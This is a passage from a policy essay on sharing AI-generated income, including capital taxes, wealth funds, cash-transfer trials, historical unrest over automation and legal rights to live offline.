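Shut-off rights would work rather like a strike, because citizens could stop a lot only if millions of them acted together. Trammell and Ho offer the idea partly to show how far control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of doing it badly. A hacker who took over the switches could black out a country, and a government that feared the switches could have them disabled. The idea is least dangerous for machines like those in a car factory, where a shutdown would lose the owners money but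 customers could wait.

### What still works under full automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that two designs are the most likely to keep reducing inequality once machines can do all essential work. One is UBC, and the other is a UBI that the state funds from capital taxes and raises in line with capital income.

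A token tax could raise a lot at first but, according to one argument, would end up with almost nothing to tax. Output requires both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, companies can copy the software onto every machine they have, so the number of machines limits growth. The owners of the machines then receive nearly all income, and software's share shrinks towards zero.

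The argument for capital taxes is stronger than the argument against token taxes. A customer's token bill covers chips and electricity as well as software. If software became almost free, most of the bill would be for chips and electricity, and a token tax would work much like a tax on compute. A company with a monopoly might also keep charging a high price for software that cost it nothing to copy.

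Growiec and colleagues are right to insist that payments grow with the economy. A payment of $15,000 is 17 per cent of American output per person today. If the payment stayed fixed while output per person grew by 10 per cent a year, it would fall to 2.5 per cent of output per person after 20 years. UBC keeps pace automatically, because the shares earn whatever capital earns. Under a UBI, capital owners would have a reason to lobby for smaller increases.

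Governments could sell permits instead of levying a tax. The AI Futures Project wants countries to cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues expect this to work much like a capital tax combined with a universal basic income, but to be harder to evade because companies would pay before they built anything.

### Alaska and Norway

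Alaska and Norway have both put oil revenue into lasting funds. Alaska saves at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which came to $1,000 each in 2025. Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services rather than dividends. Its rules allow it to spend about 3 per cent of the fund in a normal year, or roughly $9,000 per person.

Alaska's dividend competes with other state spending. The governor halved it in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians did not have to follow the usual formula. The fund itself survived, which supports Dynan and colleagues' view that a government can cut a payment more easily than it can give up ownership.

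Both funds grew from a resource that the state already controlled, whereas private investors own the AI companies. Paying every American $15,000 a year from a 4 per cent return would require a fund of about $128 trillion, far more than all the companies on the American stock market are worth. If the fund could pay out 20 per cent a year without shrinking, $26 trillion would be enough. So the fund would be affordable mainly if AI brought very high returns, and the state would have to buy shares before their prices reflected those returns.

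Korinek and Lockwood see such a fund as insurance, because it pays most if AI takes over most of the economy. Buying shares with borrowed money would also make it a gamble. A fund that borrowed $1 trillion in June 2026 to buy chip companies would have lost more than $400 billion by late November and would still owe the full $1 trillion. A broader fund would have lost much less. Governments could instead ask companies to pay a one-off tax in shares, but if the tax applied only to AI companies, officials would have to decide which companies qualify.

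A fund's managers would also have power of their own. If the fund votes its shares, politicians could use those votes to reward friends or protect failing firms. If it never votes, citizens would get the money without the extra control meant to distinguish a fund from a UBI.

### What the AI companies propose

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide some of the initial money, but The Decoder notes that OpenAI left governments and companies to work out the financing. OpenAI also suggested tax changes, including higher rates on the largest capital gains and "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026).

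Anthropic published a framework in June whose proposals depend on the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it would expand existing public investment accounts and allow them to hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* adds that people could withdraw money while changing careers. The framework reserves basic income, wealth funds and new ways of raising revenue for "unprecedented" unemployment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would in that case fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax.

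The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for sharing capital income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital owners receive the whole gain from AI while unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent, which is below the 14.8 per cent that the United States recorded in April 2020. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income, and a rule that used those figures could start the payments sooner.

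Both companies have a financial interest in these policies. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that they were moving towards selling shares to the public, and a public fund that bought AI shares would help to support the price. Taxes on tokens or compute would cut their profits. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025 and still said such taxes deserved serious study. It also says it is willing to help pay for the policies it recommends, but the offer to pay its "fair share", quoted by The Decoder, does not commit it to a specific amount because no rate has been set.

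Google DeepMind has a similar interest, since its parent company sells both AI services and the computing they run on. Imas is DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics, according to Patel. His arguments about human work and spending do not depend on his employer, but he has a conflict of interest on how heavily governments should tax AI.

### Countries that own little AI

None of these national schemes would automatically help people in a country whose AI comes from abroad. Its residents would have less income to share, yet Growiec and colleagues point out that the country could look more equal, because the people who receive the income from AI live elsewhere.

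A country in this position could tax the AI its residents buy. If competition kept the price close to cost, those residents would end up paying the tax. But if a foreign monopolist charged $100 for a service that cost $20 to provide, and customers would not pay more, a $10 tax would come out of the company's profit. Token taxes may therefore be more useful to countries without data centres than to those with them. Such a tax could provoke retaliation, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies.

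Any country with money to invest could also take Norway's approach, because Norway's fund owns shares in companies worldwide. But a fund that paid each Bangladeshi $500 a year from a 4 per cent return would need about $2.2 trillion, more than four times what Bangladesh produces in a year.

AI companies could also promise to share very large future profits. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes a "windfall clause", under which a company agrees to donate a large share of its profits above a set threshold. If a company promised half of everything above $1 trillion and earned $3 trillion, it would owe $1 trillion, or about $120 for each person in the world. Signing would cost a company little now, since none is close to such profits, but a company that reached them would have a strong incentive to get out of the promise.

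Governments could instead share part of their tax revenue. One per cent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, or nearly $150 per person. That would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by 13 per cent, and the cost to rich countries would be small if AI made them grow quickly. But voters in those countries would have to agree, and the people who most needed the money could not vote there.

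## Whether people would live well and peacefully without paid work

A payment from the state can replace the income from a job, but not the status or daily occupation the job provided. If losing those made people miserable or angry, a country could share the income from machines and still be unhappy or violent.

### A town without work

In the winter of 1931–32, a team of psychologists studied Marienthal, a small Austrian town that had depended on a textile factory until it closed around 1930. Almost everyone there had lost income, standing and occupation at once. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported that only 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants still had work. The team handed out clothes and ran sewing and gymnastics classes to get to know people without seeming to inspect them.

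In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described mass unemployment leading to apathy rather than the revolution many Marxists expected. The town had been a stronghold of the labour movement, and its people now had unlimited time to read and organise. But their borrowing from the free library fell by half, and they left political organisations that no longer charged them a fee. They also denounced one another to the authorities more often each year. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, shows that the study lent support to people who thought unemployed workers were as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries.

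Having something to do seemed to help. The researchers, hidden from view, timed people walking down the main street and found that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Many women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run.

Poverty explains a good deal of the apathy in Marienthal, though. Half of all suppers were coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld classed 14 per cent of the inhabitants as "unbroken", and they had an average of 34 schillings a month. The 47 per cent who were "resigned" had 30, and the 39 per cent who were "broken" had 23. Marienthal is therefore weak evidence about people who lose their jobs but keep a good income.

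### Income, status and something to do

Later researchers have tried to separate these losses. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed working-age men in Germany over several years. Losing a job made the men much less satisfied with their lives, and the loss of income accounted for only a small part of the drop.

Much of the rest seems to be about status. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb's *Changing Identity* (2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after. People expect an unemployed 60-year-old to be looking for work but don't expect this of a pensioner. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) similarly found that joblessness in Britain hurt people less when more of those around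 them were also out of work. There might therefore be little shame in not having a job if nobody had one.

People would still have empty hours to fill. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received a weekly payment and others received the same amount for doing a job. The job improved well-being far more than the cash alone did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, whereas a pensioner with a garden, a car and old friends may not need a job to fill the day.

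### What happened when people got cash

Several large trials have given people money without asking them to work for it.

| | United States | Germany | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | 122 people aged 21 to 40 living alone | Every adult in 44 villages, about 5,000 people |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for 3 years | €1,200 a month for 3 years | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
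| Effect on work | 1 to 2 hours less a week | Still about 40 hours a week | No less work, but more of it self-employed |
| Effect on well-being | Better in the first year only | Better, with lasting gains | Better after about two years |

The nonprofit OpenResearch organised the American trial in Texas and Illinois, and compared the recipients with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points. Their partners also worked less. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure and did not find better jobs.

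The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* gives a more favourable reading, that recipients in their twenties replaced most of the lost working hours with education. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on education when all ages were combined. In later results published in July 2025, OpenResearch found that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

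The money did not produce lasting improvements in recipients' health or happiness. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress and food security improved greatly, but only for a short time. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but after the first year their mental health was no better than the comparison group's.

*Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (WU Vienna, 2026) reports that in Germany the gains in well-being were still there 18 months after the payments ended. DW reports that recipients changed jobs more often than other participants, perhaps because the payments made it less risky. According to KVIA, the German study was open only to people earning between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, whereas many of the Americans were poor. This difference in income might explain why the results differ,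 but with only 122 German recipients, chance could also have played a part.

The Kenyan trial, run by the charity GiveDirectly, comes closest to a universal income because it pays every adult in a village. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the 44 villages receiving 12 years of payments with 100 that received nothing, and with others that received two years of payments or a lump sum of about $500 per adult. After about two years, the villages with 12-year payments had 25 per cent more businesses outside farming, and those businesses' net revenues had nearly doubled. People did less paid farm work for others and more work for themselves. They reported less depression and placed themselves about a fifth of a step higher on a ten-step ladder of life satisfaction, but they also felt less in control of their lives.

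Lump sums helped businesses as much as the 12-year payments did, but reduced depression only about half as much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because people who had invested their lump sum had nothing to fall back on if the business failed. Regular payments may therefore be better for peace of mind, even when a lump sum is equally good for the economy.

More recent results come from a separate GiveDirectly programme, which gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor Kenyan households between 2014 and 2017. Common Dreams' *Study Finds Cash Transfers Reduce Childhood Deaths by Nearly Half* reports that 48 per cent fewer babies died before their first birthday. One likely reason is that half as many women did hard physical work late in pregnancy and just after giving birth. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that recipients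 were still spending about 12 per cent more than similar households up to seven years later. GiveDirectly expects ten-year results within the next year.

None of these trials shows what would happen if nobody was expected to work. Recipients lived in societies where most adults had jobs, and they could keep their own. The American payments were worth about 40 per cent of the average recipient's household income, too little for most families to live on, and recipients knew the payments would stop. Kenya's payments last much longer, but they worked partly by letting people open shops and sell to neighbours who had more to spend. If machines ran the shops better and more cheaply, the same payments would not give people that opportunity.

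The trials are better evidence about the early part of the transition. They suggest that a modest payment would not make most people stop working, and that it would help the poorest most. They give no reason to expect that a payment would make up for losing an occupation.

### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if almost every practical problem had been solved. He assumes that technology is as good as it can get and that people govern themselves well, so nobody is poor or oppressed.

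Bostrom thinks that if machines took over only paid jobs, people could build a good life around friendship, sport, art and learning, and schools could prepare them for it. But he expects advanced technology to make many leisure activities pointless too. People exercise partly to stay fit, and a pill might keep them fit instead. They study partly to know things, and a machine might one day put the knowledge straight into their brains. A robot might look after their children better than they could.

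Bostrom thinks people would still have plenty to enjoy and do without paid work. They could feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out help from machines, such as climbing a mountain on foot. Other people can provide such goals too. For example, a woman might want her brother to give a speech at her wedding, even if a machine could give a better one.

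One objection is that goals people invent for themselves feel less serious than earning a living. A climber who gets cold and tired can decide that the summit doesn't matter. The wedding speech answers this better than the climb does, because the brother cannot cancel his sister's wish. It suggests that people without jobs would do best where others still expect things of them, as families, clubs, teams and churches do now.

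Technology could also remove boredom by changing the brain. But a person who never felt bored might still lead a boring life, and Bostrom thinks this might be a loss.

The popularity of chess is some evidence that people can care about an activity even when machines are far better at it. Marienthal suggests that free time alone is not enough for people to live well, although its people were also hungry. Bostrom asks whether a good life would be possible in a solved world, which I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might well create. People whose jobs disappear in the next ten years would have to live without paid work much earlier, while they still had bills to pay and neighbours who went to work.

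### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The largest wave of unrest in English history followed the automation of threshing, the task of beating grain loose from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of farm workers' winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. From August 1830, workers burned barns, attacked officials and smashed machines in more than 3,000 incidents. The army put the riots down, and courts passed 252 death sentences.

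Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without.

That comparison could mislead, since farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how likely their workers were to riot. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830, but not in earlier years. This method cannot fully rule out another explanation, that the bad harvest of 1830 hit wheat-growing parishes harder.

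This method gives an estimate of about 6.5 riots per machine, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Caprettini and Voth found advertisements in only 11 per cent of the parishes where rioters attacked a machine. If they missed machines at the same rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for every one they counted, and the true effect was closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

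The link between machines and riots was weaker where workers had other ways to support themselves. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where workers could look for other jobs, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was also much weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, so that more workers could still keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method for them. Voth, quoted by the American Economic Association, says that someone will always try to start a riot, but that it spreads only where conditions favor it.

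### Automation and votes

Unlike the farm workers of the 1830s, most people who lose work to machines today can vote, and several studies find that they tend to vote for radical change. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that American districts more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support Donald Trump in 2016. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if the use of robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

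Districts differ in many ways, so it helps to look at individuals. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure to robots by estimating which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, because current jobs are a poor guide. A man who lost his place in a car factory, for example, may now drive a taxi. People who were more exposed on this measure supported the radical right more, even after allowing for their views on immigration and tradition.

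These studies are about factory robots, and office workers might react differently. They also cast some doubt on whether voters who lose their wages will demand a share of the machines' income, since radical-right parties often campaign more on immigration than on redistribution. A government that such voters elect could keep public order while weakening political rights.

### The protests and attacks of 2026

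Violence over AI reached the United States in the spring of 2026. Someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The following week, in April, a 20-year-old man carrying an anti-AI manifesto allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Week's *AI*. Some people online called him a hero. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people in their twenties for allegedly firing a gun outside the same house.

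Most of the opposition has been peaceful. People protested in 42 US states in July. Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026) reports that on 6 and 7 November a coalition planned actions at 85 places across Europe, and about a hundred protesters overran a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam. The coalition wants governments to stop approving large data centres until the rules are clearer.

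Data centres were a central issue in the US midterm elections, and Americans voted overwhelmingly against them, according to Tom's Hardware. AI companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the campaign. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026).

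Lost jobs do not explain all of this anger. US unemployment was around 4 per cent, and many objections to data centres are about the buildings rather than what AI does. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, water and land, and people nearby worry about their bills. The European coalition lists jobs among many concerns, including housing, surveillance and the climate. The Week's account of the attacks does not mention any suspect having lost work to AI.

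The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose a company offers to build its own power station, recycle its water and pay a town $10 million a year. That might satisfy a family worried about its electricity bill, but it would not help a translator in the same town who has lost her clients, and paying her a basic income would not lower anyone's bill.

The two kinds of anger can still reinforce each other, because data centres are a part of AI that people can find and block. Threshing machines were a similar target. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's report argued that without data centres there would be no chips to run AI, and so no jobs lost to it.

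### When displacement turns violent

| Case | What people lost | Other work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| English farm workers, 1830 | Up to half of winter pay | Scarce far from factory towns | More than 3,000 incidents |
| US telephone operators, 1920–40 | One occupation, over two decades | Available, but at lower pay | No wave of riots |
| Marienthal, from about 1930 | Almost all wages | Almost none | Apathy and denunciations |
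| United States and Europe, 2026 | Few jobs so far | Mostly available | Large protests and a few attacks |

Hardship alone does not predict violence, since Marienthal's people lost more than the farm workers did but remained peaceful. One difference is that the farm workers could hope to get their winter work back by breaking a machine, while in Marienthal the factory had closed and there was no machine to break or employer to frighten. People there also depended on unemployment relief, which may have kept them quiet even as it shrank.

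Displacement has usually passed without riots where people could find other work. This is less reassuring about full automation, because displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to. Caprettini and Voth also stress that threshing machines took away the main winter income of a very large group of workers at once, while telephone exchanges and office computers replaced smaller groups more gradually. A sudden loss of office jobs across a whole city would be more like the spread of threshing machines that preceded the riots of 1830.

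The evidence on common land is more hopeful. Machines led to fewer riots where families could still keep a cow on the common, which gave them something to live on that did not depend on an employer. A secure basic income or part ownership of the machines might reduce unrest in the same way. It would not stop a lone attacker who hates AI for other reasons. It would probably work better if people received it before they lost their jobs than if they had to riot to get it.

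## Whether people who refuse digital life could keep their freedoms

Some governments already protect people who want to stay offline. Most of these laws are only a few years old, and many bind public offices but not banks or shops. The Amish have turned down selected technologies for more than a century, so they are better evidence of what people need in order to keep refusing technologies after the rest of the economy has adopted them.

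### Dealing with the state offline

The constitution of the République et canton de Genève (2012) has one of the plainest guarantees of a right to an offline life. Voters in the Swiss canton added it in June 2023 as part of Article 21A, which protects "digital integrity". Anyone who performs a public task must respect the right. Private parties must do so only where it suits dealings between individuals, which leaves much for courts to decide. The canton can restrict the right by law if the restriction is proportionate and serves a public interest.

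Another Swiss canton, Neuchâtel, adopted nearly the same wording in November 2024, by 40,817 votes to 3,789, according to Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel's *Arrêté promulguant un acte législatif* (2025). Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Rapport de la commission législative au Grand Conseil* (2024) explains that the clause lets residents deal with a human in the administration and protects public employees from abusive demands outside working hours. The clause does not bind private firms or directly address AI.

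The canton's government, the Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel, called the proposal mainly symbolic and warned that it could give people a false sense of security (*Avis du Conseil d'État au Grand Conseil*, 2024). The committee that drafted the clause expected it to require no extra staff and no new laws in the short term. For now, the clause mostly protects counters that already exist, and it would matter more if a later government tried to close them.

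Support for such rights is uneven. An initiative in Zurich called for a right to an offline life and a right not to be judged by a machine, according to the text published by the Kantonsrat Zürich. Swissinfo reports that 55.63 per cent of Zurich's voters rejected even a milder counter-proposal in November 2025.

A 2024 law lets public services in Brussels go digital if they keep a counter, a telephone line and post, but it allows exceptions. The Brussels Times' *Digitalisation of Brussels public services fuels fears of citizens' exclusion* reports that 24 civil society organisations challenged the law. In *Arrêt 126/2025* (2025), Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld it but read the exceptions very narrowly. An office may replace the three channels only with other non-digital services that are at least as good, such as travelling visits. It may skip some accessibility measures if they are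 too expensive, but not these channels or their equivalent. The cost per visitor will rise as fewer people use the counters, but an office cannot use that as a reason to go online-only.

The Belgian region of Wallonia adopted a decree in 2021 that keeps administrative procedures available on paper on request, according to *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues, 2026). A Belgian federal bill would require every federal administration to keep at least one free non-digital channel, but parliament had not yet approved it when The Brussels Times reported on it in *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*.

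Without such guarantees, the option to apply in person can be worth little, as in Vietnam. Dao (2026), in *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era*, reports that since July 2025 officials have had to check people's digital identity accounts even when they apply in person on paper. Since October 2025 Hanoi has refused paper documents for 25 common services, though staff at its service centres scan them for people who bring them anyway. About 30 per cent of citizens struggle to use the identity app or the national portal on their own.

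EU law does not give people an enforceable right to offline services either, as Dao points out. The European Commission has promised that public services will always be accessible in person, but nobody can sue to enforce that promise. The constitution of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein goes further. It guarantees access to government in person, in writing and online, and forbids putting anyone at a disadvantage for choosing one of these. Without this ban, an office could keep accepting paper forms but leave them unread for months.

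### Cash and private firms

Cash laws reach further into private business. Since 2023 Slovakia's constitution has guaranteed the right to pay in cash, although sellers can refuse it for good reasons. Since October 2024 Norwegian businesses that sell to consumers from fixed premises have had to accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. The rule exempts vending machines and unstaffed shops, so if machines came to run most shops, the exemption could cover most of retail unless parliament changed it.

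Switzerland's guarantee of access to cash is weaker for shoppers because it gives the central bank a constitutional duty to supply notes and coins but does not make shops accept them. Voters backed the government's proposal for the guarantee in March 2026, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026).

The European Parliament wants rules as strong as Norway's. *The EU is digital by default, but human by right* (Prajapati, 2026) describes Parliament's July 2026 position on the digital euro, a planned electronic form of central-bank money. Euro countries would have to keep cash accessible, and businesses could not refuse it. These rules will not become law until Parliament and the member governments agree.

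### The EU wallet and the right to a person

By 24 December 2026 every EU country must offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app for proving who they are and storing official documents. Using the wallet is voluntary, and the EU regulation forbids disadvantaging people who don't have one. It also requires public and private services to keep accepting other existing ways to prove identity. But these alternatives can be digital too, so a bank could meet the requirement by offering a second app. Prajapati similarly objects that the rule protects people who refuse the wallet but not people without a smartphone.

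He wants a legal right to a human alternative whenever a public service goes online, partly because a power cut can leave everyone without digital services. In April 2025, a power cut across Spain and Portugal stopped trains and cash machines and disrupted electronic payments for a day. An office would need paper records as well as staff to stay open on such a day.

Company promises are a poor substitute for laws. Carlos San Juan, a Spanish pensioner who had been a doctor, petitioned banks in 2022 to serve people better at their counters. More than 600,000 people signed it, and the banks offered a voluntary code. In December 2025 Spain passed a law that lets customers of large firms ask to speak to a person, but it doesn't cover government services.

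Denmark, which Prajapati holds up as a model for public services, makes digital self-service compulsory in many areas but exempts people who cannot manage it. Exempting only these people is cheaper than keeping a counter open for everyone, but it gives little protection to someone who could use the website and objects to it. Officials also have to decide who can't cope.

| Place | Who must provide what | Are private firms bound? | Status in December 2026 |
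|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Public bodies must respect a right to an offline life | Only where the right suits private dealings | In force since July 2023 |
| Neuchâtel | The administration must offer human contact | No | In force since November 2024 |
| Brussels | Public services must keep a counter, telephone and post, or an equivalent | No | Upheld in September 2025 |
| Denmark | Public bodies must offer an alternative to people they exempt | No | Wider exemption since 2023 |
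| Spain | Large firms must let customers ask for a person | Yes | Passed in December 2025 |
| Slovakia | Sellers must take cash unless they have a good reason | Yes | In force since 2023 |
| Norway | Staffed shops must take cash up to a limit | Yes | In force since October 2024 |
| Switzerland | The central bank must supply cash | No | Approved in March 2026 |
| EU, cash | Governments must keep cash accessible and businesses must take it | Yes | Not yet law |
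| EU, wallet | Governments must offer a wallet that nobody has to use | Yes, they may not penalise people without one | Due by 24 December 2026 |

Many people who use smartphones every day still want the option to refuse digital services. In September 2025, Swiss voters approved a state digital identity by only 50.4 to 49.6 per cent, although it is optional and the ordinary identity card remains valid, MyJoyOnline reports. In Geneva, 85 per cent of the population used the canton's online services at least once in two years. Yet the canton's finance minister insists that in-person counters must stay, according to Swissinfo's *Vers une simplification des démarches administratives à Genève*.

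### How the Amish decide what to refuse

The Amish are a Christian group best known for driving horse-drawn buggies, and almost all of them live in the United States. They use some technology. Each church district of roughly 20 to 40 families has its own rules, which its members review twice a year before communion. When a new device appears, some members usually try it while the others watch how it affects family and community life. If it seems to pull people apart, the church forbids it or limits its use.

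Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes because of the gossip and interruptions. They later accepted shared telephones in small huts outside, which let people call a doctor or a customer without having a telephone in the house. Most Amish will ride in a car but will not own one. Many Amish workshops run power tools on compressed air from a diesel engine instead of electricity from the public grid.

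Choosing which uses to allow would suit AI better than a complete ban. A community could let its members consult a medical AI system at a clinic, for example, but keep AI companions out of people's homes. This approach works because members agree to follow the same rules. A person who is alone in giving up smartphones loses touch with friends, while an Amish teenager's friends mostly don't have smartphones either.

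The Amish population has also grown quickly, from about 178,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2024, doubling about every 20 years. They have large families, and around 85 per cent or more of their children join the church.

That growth has made it impossible for most of them to keep farming. In Lancaster County, where farmland often sells for more than $20,000 an acre, most Amish men farmed in the 1970s, but at most about a third do now. Others make furniture and sheds, build houses or run market stalls. In northern Indiana, many work in factories that make recreational vehicles, and many lost their jobs when sales collapsed in 2008. As land became more expensive, the Amish came to depend more on outsiders who buy their products or employ them.

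### Exemptions and their limits

The Amish believe that a church should look after its own old and sick members, so many of them object to state insurance. In 1961 the US tax authorities seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who had refused to pay Social Security tax. The publicity helped persuade Congress to create an exemption in 1965. It covers self-employed members of religious groups that oppose insurance and provide for their dependent members, and those who claim it give up the benefits. The group must have existed continuously since the end of 1950, so a community founded today to avoid AI could not qualify.

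The Supreme Court refused to widen this exemption in *United States v. Lee* (1982). Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, had not paid Social Security tax for his Amish workers. The court accepted that paying went against his faith but ruled that a national insurance system could not work if people could opt out for religious reasons. It also held that people who choose to go into business cannot impose the limits of their own faith on laws that bind everyone else in that business. Six years later Congress exempted Amish employers and their Amish employees from the tax. Congress therefore gave the Amish more than the constitution required, and it could repeal the exemption.

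The court had been more generous in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and it fined three fathers from Amish communities $5 each for taking theirs out after eighth grade, at 14 or 15. The court ruled that the law violated the fathers' religious freedom. It relied heavily on evidence that the Amish had lived this way for centuries and supported themselves, and that one or two more years of school would make little difference to children preparing for Amish life.

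The ruling would not help most people who refuse digital life, because it protects only religious conduct. The court said that someone who rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did, would not qualify. European law may be more useful to people who refuse for secular reasons. Kużelewska and colleagues base the right to stay offline mainly on privacy and personal autonomy, which do not depend on religion. A court would still weigh these against public interests such as safety and efficient administration.

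### Children's right to leave

The Supreme Court treated *Yoder* as a conflict between parents and the state. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children should have a say. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she agreed with her father about high school. Douglas joined the Court's decision in her case but wanted the other two to be heard before the Court decided theirs. He worried that a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut might lose the chance for good.

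The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and had never argued that the children wanted to go to school. That reply was fair in this case, but it leaves open what a court should do when a 15-year-old asks to stay in school or to use technology that her parents reject.

Amish people choose whether to join the church as adults, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Those who leave before baptism can generally keep seeing their families, but those who leave afterwards may face shunning. Most stay, which could mean that they are content or that leaving is too hard. Around Holmes County, Ohio, the strictest groups keep the largest share of their children. This fits either explanation, since a group that differs more from the outside world is also harder to leave.

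People who leave a strict group can also struggle to prove who they are, because children in some of these groups grow up without a Social Security number. This would be a much bigger obstacle in a country where every payment and job application required a digital identity. Even parents who refuse to use a digital identity should have to register their children's births, so that the children can claim one later.

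Leaving also takes money. The Hutterites are a Christian group like the Amish, but they own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court decided that members expelled from a Hutterite colony had no claim to a share of its property. A state that reserves land for such communities could require, as a condition, that they pay members who leave.

AI might make it easier in some ways to leave a community that refuses digital life. A young person could catch up on missed schooling with an AI tutor, and a basic income would remove the need to find a job at once. Brain implants would be a harder case. If they worked well only in people who received them as children, parents would be making a permanent choice for their child whether they accepted an implant or refused it.

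### A refusing household's budget

An imaginary household of six owns a 30-acre farm, grows most of its own food and makes 50 pieces of furniture a year at a profit of $600 each. The household pays 1 per cent property tax on land worth $300,000 and buildings worth $100,000.

Suppose the economy then grows eightfold and land prices rise with it. Machine-made furniture becomes so cheap that the household earns only $60 for each piece it sells.

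| Per year | Today | After eightfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | $4,000 | $25,000 |
| Medical care from people | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Tools, cloth, fuel and other goods | $14,000 | $3,000 |
| Total cash needed | $26,000 | $36,000 |
| Profit from furniture | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Left over | $4,000 | −$33,000 |

Cheap machine-made goods save this household $11,000 a year but reduce its profit by $27,000. Before the growth, it could cover its expenses with a little left over, but afterwards its earnings from furniture cover less than an eighth of its property tax.

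A change in the tax would help most. Many American states already tax farmland according to what it can earn as a farm rather than what a developer would pay for it. Under that rule, the household's tax would stay at about $4,000 and its shortfall would drop to $12,000. A town could also cut its tax rate as land values rose, if its own costs had not grown as fast. If the household also accepted machine medicine for $1,000 a year, it would be only $5,000 short, and ten customers a year who still paid the old price for handmade furniture would make up the difference. The household should be able to find them if Imas is right that people will keep paying extra for human work, but this would be much harder if thousands of other households were also selling handmade furniture.

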